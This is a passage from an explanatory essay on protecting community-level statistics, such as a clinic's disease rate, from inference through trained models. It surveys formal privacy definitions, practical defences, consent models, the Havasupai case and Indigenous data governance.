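Zhang and colleagues' version of attribute privacy comes in two forms. *Dataset* attribute privacy hides a statistic of the records, which would suit the clinic if the 12% reflected only its specialist programme. *Distributional* attribute privacy hides the figure for the population the records came from, which a community would need if its own rate were the secret.

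Both forms mainly suit single statistics, such as an average. Releasing a whole dataset is harder because two populations that differ in the secret can also differ in other ways. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hiding an average when the candidate populations also differ in how spread out their values are. The data holder has to hide the spread as well to make the populations indistinguishable, and that may take unlimited noise. Similarly, if communities with a 12% share tend to be older, the clinic would also have to disguise its patients' ages.

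### When the clinic releases more than one thing

The clinic will probably retrain its model every year and publish other statistics too. With differential privacy, the epsilons of separate releases add up, so the clinic can track the total. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, show that Pufferfish gives no such guarantee. They construct a procedure that leaks nothing about the secret when run once but can reveal the whole dataset when run twice.

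Under this procedure, the clinic would publish two files of patient records, one real and one a realistic decoy. In the first file 12% of patients have the condition, and in the second 10% do. The release would look the same whichever share was true, so a reader couldn't tell from a single release which file was real. But if the clinic published the real file again with a new decoy, a reader could identify it because it would appear in both releases.

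These examples prove that the definition has no built-in protection against repeated releases, although Bai and colleagues call them pathological and no clinic would do what they describe. Bai and colleagues also prove that Pufferfish epsilons add up only if a procedure satisfies further inequalities much like those of differential privacy. They recommend rescaling the noise in existing differentially private methods to suit the secret.

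Their examples of secrets are about individuals, such as whether Bob has cancer. For a group fact, rescaling could bring back much of the noise the clinic hoped to avoid, because a share of 12% and a share of 10% differ by 100 diagnoses.

### Statistic Maximal Leakage

Another approach limits how much a release can improve an outsider's guess. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, defined a measure called maximal leakage, which covers every secret that someone might try to guess from the data. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, narrowed it to one known secret, so that the data holder can distort the data less. Their measure is

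Π = max log [Pr(guess is right after the release) / Pr(best guess is right before it)],

where the maximum is over everything an outsider might believe beforehand and every way of guessing. If Π is at most log 2, the release can at most double the chance of a correct guess, for instance from 20% to 40%. Unlike with Pufferfish, the clinic does not have to assume how its records arose. The limit also holds however outsiders process the release, and the clinic can work out a combined limit for several releases.

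One way to meet such a limit is to round the secret. The clinic could divide the shares from 0% to 20% into four equal ranges, then adjust its data so that the share is at the middle of the range containing the true value. A clinic with any share between 10% and 15% would then release data showing 12.5%. If nothing else in the data depends on the share, Π is at most log 4. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of rounding damaged a real dataset less than methods designed for attribute privacy or maximal leakage.

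But the measure counts only exact guesses, and a near miss can do just as much harm. Suppose an insurer thinks the share of patients with the condition is about equally likely to be any value from 0% to 20%, in steps of 0.01 percentage points. If the release narrows that range to between 10% and 15%, the insurer's chance of guessing the exact figure rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500. A limit of log 4 allows this fourfold increase, yet the insurer has learned enough to justify raising premiums. The same limit gives no protection if the insurer started with only two equally likely candidates, since doubling a 50% chance already gives certainty.

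### Resampling the training data

None of these guarantees is easy to apply to a trained model. In 2022, Suri and colleagues wrote that no defence with a theoretical guarantee protected such models against property inference. They tested a practical alternative, resampling, in which the trainer changes the mix of records until the sensitive trait has a neutral share. Attack accuracy fell to roughly 54–60%, where 50% is chance.

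The clinic could resample to the regional figure of 10% by leaving out 111 of its 600 patients with the condition. Resampling to 50% would mean leaving out 3,800 of the 4,400 patients without it, so the model would learn from only 1,200 records.

Defences based on noise did worse. When Suri and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 40% of the face photos used for training, the model did only slightly better than random guessing at its own task. They also trained models to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. At moderate strength, this raised the KL test's accuracy from 85.3% to 88.3% when inferring the share of women in face photos. At the highest strength, the test's accuracy fell to 58.9%, but the models also performed worse at their own task.

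### Training a language model to write about different patients

Resampling requires the original records and retraining the model. Huang and colleagues looked for a defence that works on a language model that is already trained. They used preference training, which developers normally use to make chatbots more helpful or less offensive.

Suppose the secret is the share of female patients and the target is 50%. The defender has the model write patients' messages and a second model label each patient's sex. If too many are female, training makes messages from men more likely and those from women less likely. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of this training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected texts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write new texts throughout training and rewards those that move the share towards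 the target.

The table shows how far two attacks' estimates were from the true female share, in percentage points, for Llama-1 models fine-tuned on whole dialogues. The sampling attack counts patients in the model's output, and the word-frequency attack compares word counts with those of shadow models. Always guessing 50% would be off by 13.3 points. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which Qwen-2.5 learned medical calculations.

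| Defence | Sampling | Word frequency | Correct calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 37.4% |
| Resampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 34.9% |
| Changing the randomness of word choice | 9.2 | 28.9 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 37.0% |

Preference training lowered accuracy in the calculations by less than one percentage point and defeated the sampling attack, but the word-frequency attack still did clearly better than guessing. Only resampling reduced both attacks to the level of guessing.

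Huang and colleagues' analysis suggests why. They write that the defended model would ideally be indistinguishable from one trained on data with the target share, but that a defender usually cannot check this without training such a model. Resampling trains such a model, whereas preference training only adjusts what the model writes until one attack returns the target share.

DPO's error of 17.4 points, which looks like the best protection against sampling, may be a weakness. The models' output was on average 4.3 points from the 50% target, so the error could be that large only if training pushed nearly all the models past 50%, to the opposite side from the truth. A tester who knew this could take an estimate of 54% as a sign that the true share was *below* 50%. The word counts support this reading. Without a defence, models trained on data with more women used the word "his" less, with a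 correlation of −0.93. After DPO, the correlation on a set of new prompts was +0.54.

The protection also weakened when the tester changed the wording. On four prompts the defender had not used in training, the sampling attack's average error was 4.2 points with no defence, 7.6 with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO. The word "her" remained almost as closely tied to the true share as before.

In another experiment, closer to the clinic's case, about 12.7% of the dialogues concerned digestive disorders, and Huang and colleagues set a target of 5%. With no defence, the sampling attack was off by 0.8 points. Preference training raised the error to between 4 and 5 points, so the share estimated from the models' texts was still about 8% or 9%. Someone who knew the target would suspect that the true share was higher.

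Huang and colleagues describe shadow models that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Testers still need to test preference training with shadow models trained in the same way as the target, a test that differentially private training failed.

### Fair fine-tuning

Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, builds on the idea that a model reveals which group it learned from by treating groups differently. The defender further trains a model from one group on data from another, with a penalty for unequal errors based on equalised odds, a fairness standard that compares people with the same actual outcome. For the clinic, this would require the model to wrongly flag the same proportion of patients with the condition as without it, among those who kept their appointments. The defender also mixes in some of the original data to preserve what the model learned from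 the first group.

Naidu proves a limit on what he calls the tester's advantage:

Adv ≤ Δ × W,

where Δ is the largest gap in the model's rate of positive predictions between groups with the same outcome, and W measures how much the two candidate populations differ in their group make-up. W is 1 if each population contains only one group. It is about 0.07 for the clinic's candidates of 5% and 12%.

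The proof, however, measures advantage as the difference between one model's rates of positive predictions on the two populations. In Suri and Evans's game, advantage depends on how reliably a tester can tell which population *trained* the model, and a tester with enough queries can exploit very small differences. A model could treat patients with and without the condition identically and still reveal the share of patients who have it through how often it predicts missed appointments overall.

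Naidu tested the defence on models trained on a single group, such as men. The table shows the gap between the model's accuracy on that group and its accuracy on the other group. The loss test relies on this gap.

| Data | First group, then second | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Men, women | 14.3 points | 2.5 points |
| Census income | White, non-white | 15.3 points | 3.7 points |
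| German credit | Men, women | 14.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Reoffending | African-American, Caucasian | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Face photos | White, non-white | 7.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Online biographies | Men, women | 5.2 points | 0.9 points |

Differentially private training left the gap between men and women in the census data at 13 to 14 points. Fair fine-tuning reduced the models' accuracy on the first group from 79.6% to 75.7% in the test on sex and from 79.7% to 71.1% in the test on race. It worked less well when the second group was small. For law students, where white students outnumbered non-white students five to one, the gap fell from about 50 points to 25.

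The fairness penalty may not be the main reason the method helps. When Naidu removed the penalty but kept the extra data, the gap between men and women still fell from 14.3 to 4.2 points, which is most of the improvement. Like resampling, the method seems to help mainly by changing the mix of people the model learns from. With a very strong penalty, errors became almost equal across groups, but the gap widened to 10.8 points.

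The loss test also could not show whether the defence helps in ordinary mixed populations. When men made up 90% or less of the original training data, the gap was at most 1.6 points with or without the defence, so the test had almost nothing to detect. Naidu did not try the KL test, which finds far more.

### Rewriting the data

If the clinic wanted to share its patients' messages rather than a model, it could use QuanText, a 2026 method by Wang and colleagues based on Statistic Maximal Leakage. It has five steps:

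1. The data holder chooses which traits to preserve, such as topic and sentiment, and learns from a public dataset how they depend on one another.
2. It creates a set of candidate distributions for those traits, spread as far apart as possible.
3. It finds the candidates closest to the real data and picks one of them at random.
4. It draws a new combination of traits for each text from the chosen distribution.
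5. It matches texts to combinations so that as few traits as possible change, and a language model rewrites each text to fit.

Suppose the clinic has six candidates, with shares of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and chooses between the two closest to the true share. If the true share were 12%, it would release messages in which either nobody or 20% of patients had the condition. An outsider who saw 20% and knew the method would learn only that the true share was below 40%.

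With QuanText, an outsider's chance of guessing the secret when there is one trait rises, in theory, by at most a factor of γ/k. Here γ is the number of candidates, and k is how many of the closest ones the data holder chooses from. In the clinic's example, this limit is 6/2 = 3. This assumes that the language model follows its instructions perfectly and that a patient's writing style reveals nothing about the trait.

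The limit weakens quickly as traits are added. Wang and colleagues' main test used 3,000 tweets, each with one of five topics, a stance and a sentiment. QuanText needs one distribution for topics, five for stances and five for sentiments, so the factor is (γ/k)¹¹. At γ/k = 2, the strictest setting in the test, the factor is 2,048, so an outsider with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the share could in theory raise that chance to about 20%. At γ/k = 4, the factor exceeds 4 million, and the formula no longer rules out the same outsider knowing the share with certainty.

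The method did better in practice than this suggests. The tester had a language model label each released tweet and counted the labels. When the secret was the share of tweets about legalising abortion, tightening γ/k from 12 to 2 raised the tester's error from about 1 percentage point to 10 and lowered an overall quality score from 0.85 to 0.77. Two methods of generating differentially private text left the tester's error low at every setting.

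That tester assumed the labels were accurate. Wang and colleagues designed QuanText to stop outsiders from recovering the secret through related traits, but they did not test it against such an attack. Their quality score measures how closely the new texts resemble the originals, not whether a model trained on them would work. This matters for medical records because a rewritten message could combine a patient's details with an illness the patient never had.

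### Secrets the clinic did not think to hide

All four practical defences require the data holder to name the secret in advance. If the clinic resamples its data to disguise how common the condition is, an outsider can still estimate how many patients are addicted to drugs. The clinic could add more secrets to the list, but each one constrains the training data further, and nobody can list every fact that might later embarrass a community.

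Related traits can also reveal a named secret. Suppose the clinic leaves out 111 patients with the condition to bring the share down to 10%. If contaminated water causes the condition, many of the other 4,400 patients, who drink the same water, may have milder complaints that doctors elsewhere rarely see. Someone who has compared many communities could recognise that pattern and infer a high share. To prevent this, the clinic would have to disguise the complaints as well.

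A defence can also fail when the tester changes methods. Suri and colleagues describe an earlier technique by Stock and colleagues, in which the trainer builds a meta-classifier like one an attacker might use and adjusts the model until the meta-classifier fails. The technique required hundreds or thousands of extra models, greatly reduced performance, and did not protect against a different kind of meta-classifier.

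### When hiding the share harms patients

Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable when the secret matters to the task. In *Making Sense of Private Advertising*, Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025) prove that any advertising system with even minimal value to advertisers is incompatible with attribute privacy. Suppose a meal-kit company runs one advertisement with a toddler and one without. If the toddler version sells more, the company learns that its audience probably includes many parents. Differentially private sales figures would not prevent this, because the company cannot find out which advertisement works without learning something about the people who saw it.

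Hiding the clinic's 12% rate of the condition could harm the community's health. Suppose the clinic trains another model to decide who should be tested for the condition. A certain symptom affects 80% of people with the condition and 10% of everyone else, so among the clinic's 5,000 patients, 480 with the condition and 440 without it have the symptom. The true chance that a patient with the symptom has the condition is 480/920, or 52%.

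If the clinic resampled its records to a 10% share, the model's estimate of that chance would be 47%, and at a 4% share it would be 25%. A model that recommends a test whenever the chance is above 40% would still work at the 10% share. At 4%, it would recommend a test for none of the 920 patients, and 480 people with the condition would go undiagnosed unless a doctor intervened.

Resampling to 10% does little damage, but it also hides little, because anyone who assumed the regional figure would already have been off by only 2 points. A more unusual community has more to hide, but a model that treats it as typical will also work less well for it.

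False shares can also mislead people who are trying to protect a group. Huang and colleagues warn that someone could use their defence to hide demographic bias in training data. A regulator who tested a defended model to check whether its training data included enough women would get the figure the developer chose.

The clinic could avoid the harm to patients by sharing only the altered model and correcting its predictions in private. To undo the change from 12% to 4%, it would multiply the odds of each prediction by (0.12/0.88) / (0.04/0.96) ≈ 3.3, which turns the 25% back into 52%. This works only while the corrected predictions stay inside the clinic. If the scheduling company also needed accurate predictions, it would have to receive the corrected ones and could estimate the 12% from them.

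## Can individual consent protect a community?

The defences so far leave the decision about the 12% with the clinic. Individual consent gives that decision to the patients. The clinic explains what it wants to do with their records and trains its model only on the records of those who agree. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014), Barocas and Nissenbaum trace the central role of consent in privacy rules to a 1973 report to the US government, and describe consent as an attempt to make the handling of data a matter of individual choice.

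The case for consent is strong when the risk falls on the person who decides. Patients differ in how much they value research and how much they would mind a stranger seeing their records, and they usually know their circumstances better than the clinic does. If Ana fears someone could extract her diagnosis from the model, she can refuse, and the model will not contain her record.

### The tyranny of the minority

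Ana's refusal does much less to protect the 12% figure, because other people's records reveal it too. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this problem the "tyranny of the minority", in which a few people who agree to disclose something about themselves can expose many others who resemble them.

Their example is the US retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Some had told the company by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what these women bought that other shoppers did not, then looked for the same purchases in everyone else's records. The women on the registry must have been a tiny share of Target's customers, but their data let the company guess which of the others were pregnant.

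Ana could be exposed in the same way. If her neighbours consent to the use of their data, a model can learn from it that people who take a certain medicine and skip morning appointments usually have the condition. Anyone who knows those two things about Ana can then use the model to infer that she probably has it too.

Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's refusal matters less as the people who agree become a more representative sample. In the clinic's case, it hardly matters. If one patient with the condition withdraws, the share of patients who have it falls from 12.00% to 11.98% (599 of 4,999), and if one without it withdraws, the share rises very slightly.

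This gives patients little reason to refuse. Suppose the clinic offers a $10 voucher to everyone who agrees, and the condition costs an insurer $5,000 a year per patient. A patient with the condition would lower the expected cost per resident by about 88 cents by refusing, so taking the voucher looks sensible. But if everyone takes it and the insurer learns the 12%, each resident may pay $400 more.

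### How many patients would have to refuse?

Mass refusal has more effect, but less than one might expect. The table shows the standard error of an estimate from the remaining records if patients refuse at random.

| Patients who refuse | Records left | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,500 | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 2,500 | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 500 | 1.4 points |
| 95% | 250 | 2.0 points |
| 99% | 50 | 4.6 points |

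If only 500 patients took part, the estimate would usually fall between 9% and 15%, so an insurer could conclude that the community's rate is well above 4%. About 95% of patients would have to refuse before the clinic's records were no more informative than the region's public figure of 10%.

These errors apply to someone who can count the records. A tester who has only the model makes further errors, which can be larger than the effect of refusal. If the tester's estimates are already typically off by 2 points, and the attack works equally well on a model trained on 500 records, the total error rises only to √(2² + 1.4²) ≈ 2.4 points.

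### When refusal is not random

People with a stigmatised condition may be more likely to refuse than their neighbours. Suppose half of the 600 refuse, along with a fifth of the other 4,400. The clinic is left with 300 patients with the condition and 3,520 without it, so the share in its records is 7.9%.

This biases the figure without reliably hiding it. An outsider who knows roughly how often each group refuses can divide 300 by 0.5 and 3,520 by 0.8 to recover the original 600 and 4,400. Anyone who sees the list of refusals also has more reason to suspect that the people on it have the condition, since 300 of the 1,180 patients who refused (25%) do.

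Refusals can also bias the records the other way, making the condition look more common than it is. If patients with the condition hope that research will find a cure, 90% of them might agree, compared with half of everyone else. The share in the records would then be 19.7%, and an insurer relying on that figure would expect to pay $985 per resident instead of $600.

Some evidence suggests that people who worry about their data are more likely to refuse to share it. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied the choices of couples in an Australian genetic screening programme. Among couples in which at least one partner had contacted the programme with questions about data, 26% of answers to requests for permission were "yes", compared with 66% overall. But only 19 people in these couples recorded choices,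 and the study did not test whether people with a particular illness refused more often.

### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai went to court over consent after scientists used their blood samples to study ancient migrations. The tribe, which lives at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, had about 650 members. Diabetes affected 45% of its men and 50% of its women, according to *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010).

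In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with the disease. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the tribe would probably not be interested. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), she almost immediately applied for a grant to study schizophrenia. The court took most of its facts from an investigation that the university's governing board commissioned, and at that stage of the case it had to read them in the tribe's favour.

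#### What the members agreed to

The tribal council approved research on diabetes in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. Over the next few years, researchers took blood from more than 200 people. Over 100 signed a form on which the stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". But Drabiak-Syed reports that the researchers presented the project as a study of diabetes. From 1991 the man collecting the samples asked only for spoken consent, because people were reluctant to sign. Markow maintained that he had collected written forms and that they were lost when she moved to another university.

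#### What researchers did with the blood

By late 1991 Markow had reported that the members' genes varied too little to explain the diabetes, but researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the samples. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers and dissertations based on them, 15 of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding or migration.

Markow's grant application also made a highly stigmatising claim about the Havasupai as a group, putting their rate of schizophrenia at 7%, compared with 1% in other populations. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services at the village clinic said he knew of no study that could have produced the 7% figure.

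People still dispute whether anyone went on to study schizophrenia in the tribe. The science writer Ricki Lewis later argued that the alleged wrongs had never happened. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* replies that Markow may not have published on the subject, but that she could not produce the consent forms or the grant proposal. According to Drabiak-Syed, Markow argued in her defence that the consent form's wording allowed research on any disease or behavioural problem.

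#### The harm and the lawsuits

The tribe learned of the other research in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member who was studying at the university, attended a doctoral student's presentation. She asked whether he had permission to use the blood and got no clear answer. That May the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

The Havasupai members said the work on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatised them, and that the migration research contradicted their belief that they originated in the canyon. One complained that the researchers had "challenged our identity and our origins with our own blood", according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). Lawyers for a group of members said many now feared going to the clinic, and the journalist Jana Bommersbach interviewed a woman who had stopped using it.

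The tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. A federal court dismissed the members' informed consent claim because they had agreed to have their blood drawn and understood what that involved. By its reasoning, even a lie about the purpose would not have invalidated their consent. The court also rejected their privacy claims because they had given the blood voluntarily for research.

Claims of negligence and emotional distress survived and went to a state court. That court dismissed both suits because the letters sent beforehand lacked facts to support the sums demanded, which included $50 million for the tribe. The Court of Appeals reinstated the suits in November 2008 on this procedural point, without deciding what the members had consented to.

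According to *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010), the university agreed in April 2010 to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members. It also had to return the blood and the research documents, end its approvals for research on the samples, and list every institution that had received samples.

#### Would better consent have helped?

Because the case ended in a settlement, it set no legal rule about how far researchers may go beyond what participants expect. It does show that a signature is weak evidence of agreement when the form differs from what participants were told in conversation. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* concludes that the form's wording would have permitted the later studies, although ancient migration is hard to describe as a disorder. It recommends letting participants choose between options such as any research,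 diabetes research only, or nothing beyond the current study.

Such a form would probably have prevented much of the dispute, since many donors would have chosen diabetes only. But it would not have protected the roughly two-thirds of the tribe who gave no blood. Even if all 200 or so donors had freely agreed to any research, the migration papers would have contradicted the beliefs of about 450 people whom nobody had asked. Only a decision by the whole tribe could have covered them.

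The case is also limited as evidence about models. The researchers set out to study these subjects and had the blood samples, so they didn't need to extract facts from a trained model.

### Broad and dynamic consent

The Havasupai form resembled what researchers now call broad consent, in which people agree to a range of future studies whose details are not yet known. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026) describes broad consent as the internationally endorsed default for collections of research samples. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines that allow broad consent with safeguards. The research area must be clearly defined, and people must be able to withdraw.

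*Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* (Nogel, 2026) explains why AI makes broad consent harder to justify. Researchers can reanalyse stored genetic data whenever models improve, so a sample may support conclusions that neither the donor nor the researcher could have foreseen. Nogel proposes keeping broad consent within stated limits, listing approved projects in a public register, and reviewing consent when a model's purpose changes substantially.

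These limits would have helped the Havasupai donors, but they would do little for the clinic's community. If patients agree to research on their condition, their consent clearly covers finding out how common it is. Their neighbours who refused would still share the consequences.

Dynamic consent gives people finer control by letting them choose on a website which kinds of research and organisation may use their data, and change their minds later. Haas and colleagues studied how 18,212 people used such a system. Only 23.5% recorded any detailed preferences, and the rest gave broad consent. Among those who used the website and recorded nothing, 91% never opened the page for doing so. When staff sat with participants during enrolment, all the participants answered.

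Only 6.7% of people who had set preferences on the website changed any, and about 60% of the changes came within an hour of their first answers. One person made changes after news broke of a data breach at a health insurer.

Of those who did choose, about 78% allowed universities to use their data, 59% allowed governments and 34% allowed companies, while 68% permitted research on populations and ancestry. These choices deserve respect, but they would not keep the clinic's figure secret. If a random 34% of the clinic's patients agreed, their 1,700 records would still give an estimate of the figure with a standard error of about 0.6 points.

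A working group on brain organoids (small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from donated cells) considered dynamic consent but did not recommend adopting it widely. According to *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, the group thought the evidence of benefit was not yet strong enough, and expected that researchers would avoid cells whose donors might change their minds.

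Researchers may not need donors' consent. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* reports that US regulators have treated research on samples with no link to a donor's identity as outside the rules on human subjects. It warns that research on such samples can still harm a group if the samples are labeled with the group's name.

### Opt-outs, deletion and unlearning

The European Health Data Space, an EU law that opens health records to research and policymaking, includes everyone who does not opt out. According to *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), people can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse the decision. An opt-out does not automatically apply when a patient receives care in another member state. Nogel notes that the rules on research use will apply from March 2029.

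An opt-out usually protects a community less than an opt-in, because everyone who never hears of the opt-out stays in the data. Li (2026) argues that an opt-out is meaningful only if people know that someone may use their data and understand what that involves. Even if half of the clinic's patients knew enough and opted out, the estimate would typically be off by only half a point.

Patients may also change their minds after the clinic has trained its model. Deleting Ana's record from the clinic's files does not change the model. The clinic could retrain the model without her record, or use machine unlearning, a set of techniques that try to produce the same result with less computation. If unlearning works perfectly, the clinic ends up with the model it would have trained on the other 4,999 patients. Between 11.98% and 12.00% of them have the condition, so the model still reveals the same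 fact.

A better unlearning method would not protect the community, because unlearning aims to remove only one person's influence. Differential privacy also fails to hide the 12% figure, because it is designed to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model.

Unlearning many records at once could change the figure. If all 600 patients with the condition withdrew, the clinic would have a model of a community in which nobody had it. But the scheduling company might still have the old model, and comparing the two could reveal what the clinic had removed. Deletion also can't make people forget a fact they have already learned. After the Havasupai won the right to get their blood back, other scientists still knew what they had read in the published papers.

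The law may also restrict deletion. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines explain when researchers may limit people's rights to erasure and to object, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

### What consent can still do

Consent still matters, because Ana may not want to take part in research that could harm her neighbours, even if her refusal will not prevent it. Asking her treats the decision as hers, and using her record without asking wrongs her whether or not anyone learns anything new. The organoid working group makes the related point that some refusals are a sign that a consent process works.

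Consent also affects whether people trust the organisations that hold their data. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of published research, reports that using people's data without consent could weaken trust, while open consent practices could build it, especially among under-represented groups. The woman who stopped going to the village clinic because she felt deceived lost access to care. Honest consent could have prevented that harm even if the scientific findings had been the same.

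Barocas and Nissenbaum would also keep consent, but they object to making it the only safeguard, because almost any use then becomes acceptable once people have agreed. They point out that in medicine, an ethics board has normally judged a study's risks and benefits before a patient sees the consent form. The clinic's patients could reasonably expect someone to have considered whether a scheduling model should reveal information about their community's health at all.

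Refusal can protect a group if enough people refuse together, but an outsider might still estimate the 12% from other data, and the patients would lose any benefits the model offered. *Our Theater of Anonymity* notes that many people in rare-disease communities have argued that the benefits of open data sharing can outweigh the privacy risks, including those to the community.

Texas had kept about 5 million blood spots from newborn babies without asking their parents. The law professor Hank Greely, interviewed in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, says the FBI used them to estimate how common certain genetic markers were in the population. Parents were outraged when they found out, and a lawsuit followed. Texas then passed a law requiring parents' consent for research, and the existing spots had to be incinerated.

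That outcome depended on a legal remedy that covered every sample. If parents could only have withdrawn their own children's spots, and a random 99% of them had done so, 50,000 spots would have remained. The FBI could still have used those to estimate the frequency of a marker carried by 12% of people, with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points.

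## Can community consent or limits on use do better?

Under community consent, a body that represents a group gives or refuses permission, in addition to or instead of the members' individual choices. A community that makes its own decisions could use this to protect every family at once, as the Texas law did. If the clinic needed permission from a community council, a single refusal would cover all 5,000 records, and the scheduling company would have no model to study. The council could also give permission with conditions, such as a ban on selling anything the company learns about residents' health.

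### How a tribal review board decides

Some of the most established bodies of this kind belong to Native American tribes, which can make law for their own land. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board dates from 1996, and the Navajo research code sets conditions for anyone who does health research in the tribe's territory. According to its *Message from Chair*, the board is also the ethics board for the Navajo Area of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans.

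Suppose the clinic is on Navajo land and a university wants to train a model on its records. The researchers would first ask the chapters (local Navajo governments) where the patients live for resolutions supporting the project. They would then send the board their research plan and consent forms, and present the project in person at one of its monthly meetings. The board could approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. If it approved, the researchers would have to report back regularly and show the board any paper before publishing it. The tribe would own the data.

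The review before publication matters most for the 12% figure. A university ethics board usually decides before a study starts, when nobody knows what it will find. The Navajo board also sees the results, so it can object to a stigmatising figure or to how a paper explains it. The board could also require its review before anyone releases a trained model. The clinic's test plan would give it some evidence for that decision. For example, the board might hold back any model that let a tester estimate the share more than 1 percentage point better than they could from public figures.

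The board's authority applies only within the tribe's territory, however, so it could not prevent a search company elsewhere from estimating the same figure from residents' searches. Its code also covers only research. A scheduling tool that a clinic buys to fill appointments may count as ordinary administration, in which case nobody would submit it to the board.

### Principles for Indigenous data

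In the late 1990s, First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) while running their own health survey. Under these principles, a First Nation collectively owns the information about its people, controls how others collect and use it, and can see it no matter who holds it. The First Nation should also hold the data itself where possible, because whoever has the files can ignore the owner's wishes.

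Possession is useful for models too. The clinic's community could keep the appointment model on its own server, and the scheduling company would send each patient's details and get back a prediction, without access to the model's parameters. But the KL test that worked on the Texas hospital models needed only predictions, so the community would also have to limit which queries the company could send.

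The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all the FAIR principles without benefiting the people they describe. Under CARE, the clinic would have to show what residents gain from the model, perhaps shorter waits, and give them authority over its use. Neither OCAP nor CARE is legally binding unless a government or funder writes the principles into a law or contract.

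In 2010 scientists published genetic data from four San men in Namibia, each of whom had agreed to take part. San organisations complained that nobody had consulted them and that the publication included insulting material. After this dispute, San leaders in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017, which requires researchers to take their proposals to the San Council. The code also raises the possibility of a published blacklist of unethical researchers. A blacklist could deter a university team that hopes to come back, but it would do little to deter a company that already has the data.

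### What have these bodies decided about AI?

No tribal review board appears to have published a decision on whether someone may train a model on tribal members' health records. In November 2025, the Native Nations Center for Tribal Policy Research believed no Tribal Nation had adopted a law regulating AI, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Sovereign Snapshot AI in a Tribal Context* (2025).

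Tribal governments have mostly started by regulating AI use in their own offices. The Cherokee Nation signed its first AI policy in August 2025. Its principal chief, Hoskin (2025), writes in *Cherokee Nation prepares for the future* that the policy grew out of a task force he created in 2024, partly to find ways to protect sensitive data about citizens. The policy lists approved uses for staff, such as summarising public information and drafting communications, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture*. Norman (2025) reported in *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy* that fluent speakers must approve any use of AI that involves the Cherokee language. This requirement amounts to community consent for one kind of data, but it binds only the tribe's own departments.

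The Navajo Nation may go further. The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026), a bill posted for public comment in July, would adopt an AI policy statement and set up a working group.

In an earlier case from New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected hundreds of hours of recorded speech from its community, built its own speech recogniser and declined to give the recordings to outside companies. OpenAI later released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training data included more than a thousand hours of Māori speech from the internet. Te Hiku Media's refusal protected its own recordings, but it could not stop others from training models on Māori speech from other sources.

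Arizona's health department made the broadest recent commitment on health data in April 2026, when it adopted a policy on Indigenous data after working on it with the state's 22 tribes. The policy covers all staff and contractors who handle data for the department, whether or not they are doing research, according to the Arizona Department of Health Services' *ADHS and Tribal Nations Advance Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy* (2026). The department planned to train its teams and then include tribal concerns in its project approvals. A scheduling tool that avoided review by a research board might therefore be reviewed under a policy like this. It is too early to know how the department will treat a request to train a model.

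### Data trusts and cooperatives

Most communities have no government of their own, but their members could set up a body to act for them. In a data trust, people give control over their data, or over their legal rights to it, to trustees who must act in their interests. Members of a data cooperative own it and vote on how to run it. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores members' health data and lets each member choose which studies may use it.

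Trustees who negotiate for all the patients would solve the voucher problem, because they would weigh the $400 rise in premiums against the $10 voucher.

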